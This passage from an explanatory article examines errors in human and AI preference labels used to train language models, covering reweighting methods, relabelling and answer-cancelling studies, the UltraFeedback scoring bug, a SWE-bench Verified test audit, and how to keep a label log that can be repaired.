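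Adding more annotators wouldn't solve this problem if they had heard the same hint, or if they all worked under the kind of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect shifts preferences.

Xu and colleagues address the first problem by estimating a separate flip probability for each pair. Their method predicts this probability from how long the answers are, how predictable their wording is, and how differently the language model scores them. Training alternates between improving these predictions and improving the language model.

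A label that contradicts the language model then has less influence. Suppose the model gives A an 88% chance of winning, but the log records B as the winner. In ordinary DPO, that label has a weight of 0.88. Its weight falls to 0.43 if the estimated flip probability is 10%, and to 0.05 if it is 40%. If the estimate is above 50%, the label counts as evidence for A.

The method should train a model about as well as clean labels would, provided the flip probabilities are accurate. But it relies partly on the language model being trained to identify suspect labels. Xu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. If many annotators vote for long answers regardless of quality, the language model could learn that general pattern early too, and honest votes for short answers could then be treated as flips. The method also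 uses only the answers, so it can't detect that one careless person produced most of the bad labels.

Errors that cluster on hard items can do less damage than Wu's swaps of close calls suggest. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which labels are most often wrong near the boundary between two kinds of answer. The correctly labelled examples then lie mostly away from the boundary, where the two kinds are easy to tell apart, and the paper can extend its guarantees for uniform flips to this case. Wu's swaps, by contrast, reversed every selected close call, leaving no correct labels in that group.

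### Asking people again

A developer can pay people to replace wrong labels instead of adjusting for them. Relabelling everything would roughly double the cost, so the developer has to choose which items to relabel. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a system in which people label the items that are hardest for a model. In existing datasets, those items are difficult to distinguish from items with wrong human labels, because the model's scores look similar in both cases.

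To clean up two public datasets, *RLTHF* reversed the labels its model disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of Reddit TL;DR. Language models trained on the altered datasets improved more than those trained on the originals, so the reversals seem to have done more good than harm. But a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were not necessarily false, because some of those reversed may have recorded honest minority preferences. The paper then used the altered labels as the correct answers in all its experiments, so those experiments could not reveal which reversals were mistakes.

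A developer can also cancel labels that are unlikely to change a result and spend the money saved on relabelling harder items. Liao and colleagues tested the cancellation step. They define a "minority report" as an answer that differs from the eventual majority or says "can't solve". Their main dataset contains 1,035,840 answers from 94 workers on a professional platform to yes-or-no questions about people in street photographs, such as whether someone was on a bicycle. Each question went to between five and twelve workers, and 4.2% of the answers were minority reports.

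The researchers replayed this log and simulated a rule for cancelling planned answers. After collecting everything for the first 36 hours, the rule worked as follows:

1. Keep the answer if the worker or the question is new.
2. Keep it if the question has fewer than three votes so far, or if more than 20% of them disagree with the majority.
3. Otherwise, estimate the chance that this worker will disagree with the majority, and cancel the answer if that chance is above a cut-off.

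The rule could cancel 35% of the planned answers and still keep more than 99.9% of the majority labels when the estimates were updated every hour. That would have saved about 92 hours of work. A more cautious cut-off would have cancelled 22% and saved about 58 hours. Cancelling the same number of answers at random changed more of the majority labels. Updating the estimates only once a day limited the cancellations to about 13%.

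The rule preserves the majority's mistakes along with its correct answers. It also removes the people who are likely to disagree, so the remaining log would look more unanimous than the workers were. That may be acceptable for a question about a bicycle, but it would be a poor way to find out what people think of a chatbot's tone. At the 35% setting, 9 of the 87 remaining workers would have lost more than half their work.

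Extra votes help only on items that most annotators get right. If each person has a 20% chance of error and they judge independently, a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. If 60% of annotators misread an item, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. Asking more people from the same group would then make the wrong label look better supported. Harvey and colleagues point out that fixing annotations at scale without known right answers means changing part of the process before annotating again. That might mean rewriting the guideline or recruiting people who know the subject better.

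Liao and colleagues' data also show how disagreement changed during a work session, meaning a stretch without a break of ten minutes or more. For the street photographs, the fitted odds of a minority report fall to almost 40% below their starting level after about 1.6 hours, then return to that level after about 3.2 hours. Workers may have warmed up and then tired, but the median session after the first 36 hours lasted only 41 minutes, so the later rise depends on few long sessions. In a second dataset with 18 workers, the curve was not significant in the full statistical model.

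The cancelling rule didn't use time at work, because cancelling tasks would have changed how long people worked. A developer could still use the curve to choose which labels to recheck, for example by starting with answers given more than three hours into a session.

### Two faults that don't prove misreporting

A dataset can have serious errors even if every annotator reported honestly. UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets that Shen and colleagues tested, contains ratings that GPT-4 gave to chatbot answers. Wu describes a scoring bug in the dataset that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. The corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of all examples.

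Software changed the scores that GPT-4 had given, so this was misrecording, and no human annotator could have caused it. Robust DPO assumes that labels flip at random, but a bug changes scores according to some rule. A reward model could learn that rule and look accurate in testing if the test labels came from the same faulty file.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers have used to measure how well AI models fix real software. People screened the problems before release to remove unsuitable ones. A model solves a problem if its solution passes automated tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found faults in at least 16% of the whole set. The rate among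 the other problems could be much lower, since unfair tests are one reason models fail.

The audit shows that the screening missed many faults, but it doesn't show that the screeners lied or skipped the work. A screener could read a test carefully, think it fair, and not foresee an unusual but correct solution that the test would reject two years later. The screening instructions may also have set a different standard from the auditors'. Showing that a screener's "suitable" label was a false report would require that person's record, the instructions at the time, and evidence of what the screener checked or believed.

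### A log that can be repaired

Each kind of repair needs information that many logs discard. If the log keeps only the majority verdict, nobody can reweight the votes with the Dawid-Skene method or remove the labels of someone who turns out to have shared an account. A repairable log would keep at least the following:

| What the log keeps | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every individual label, with a pseudonym for the annotator | Reweighting votes or removing one person's labels |
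| The order of items and the position of each answer on screen | Finding slips after long gaps, and labels affected by a display fault |
| The version of the guideline and of the software | Finding every label made under a faulty rule or release |
| Repeated items, cancelled answers and "no preference" responses | Estimating errors separately for easy and hard items |
| Corrections as new entries, with their author, date and reason | Reversing a correction that was itself wrong |

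Corrections should never erase the original entry. Suppose the company discovers that one software release swapped the two boiler emails on screen but saved them in their original order:

| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R-0417, guideline version 3, software release 12 | B slightly better |
| 2 | Software audit | Release 12 swapped the answers on screen, so entry 1 should count as A |
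| 3 | A reviewer, guideline version 4 | B slightly better, because the new guideline rewards detail |

The developer can calculate a training label from whichever entries it trusts. If the audit turns out to be mistaken, the developer can disregard entry 2 and still have the original choice. If the audit had changed B to A in entry 1, an engineer who later reran the same repair would have changed it back to B. Entry 3 is a new judgment under a new rule, so it doesn't show that R-0417 made a mistake under the old one.

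Corrections can be as wrong as the labels they replace, so the log needs to record what each reviewer saw. Extra detail also exposes annotators to more surveillance, but most of these repairs need only a pseudonym for each annotator and the order of the items. The company can restrict access to a separate file that links the pseudonyms to real names.

Public datasets need a similar system. Harvey and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which practitioners regularly found wrong labels in public data but generally didn't document or publish them. Each new user may then have to find the same errors again. If corrections were kept in a shared list, separate from the original file, later users could apply them or check them first.

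Correcting the labels in a log doesn't change a model already trained on them. A developer who records which version of the labels was used to train each model can at least identify the affected models. The developer can then retrain a small reward model on the corrected labels and count how many of its choices change before deciding whether to retrain the language model.
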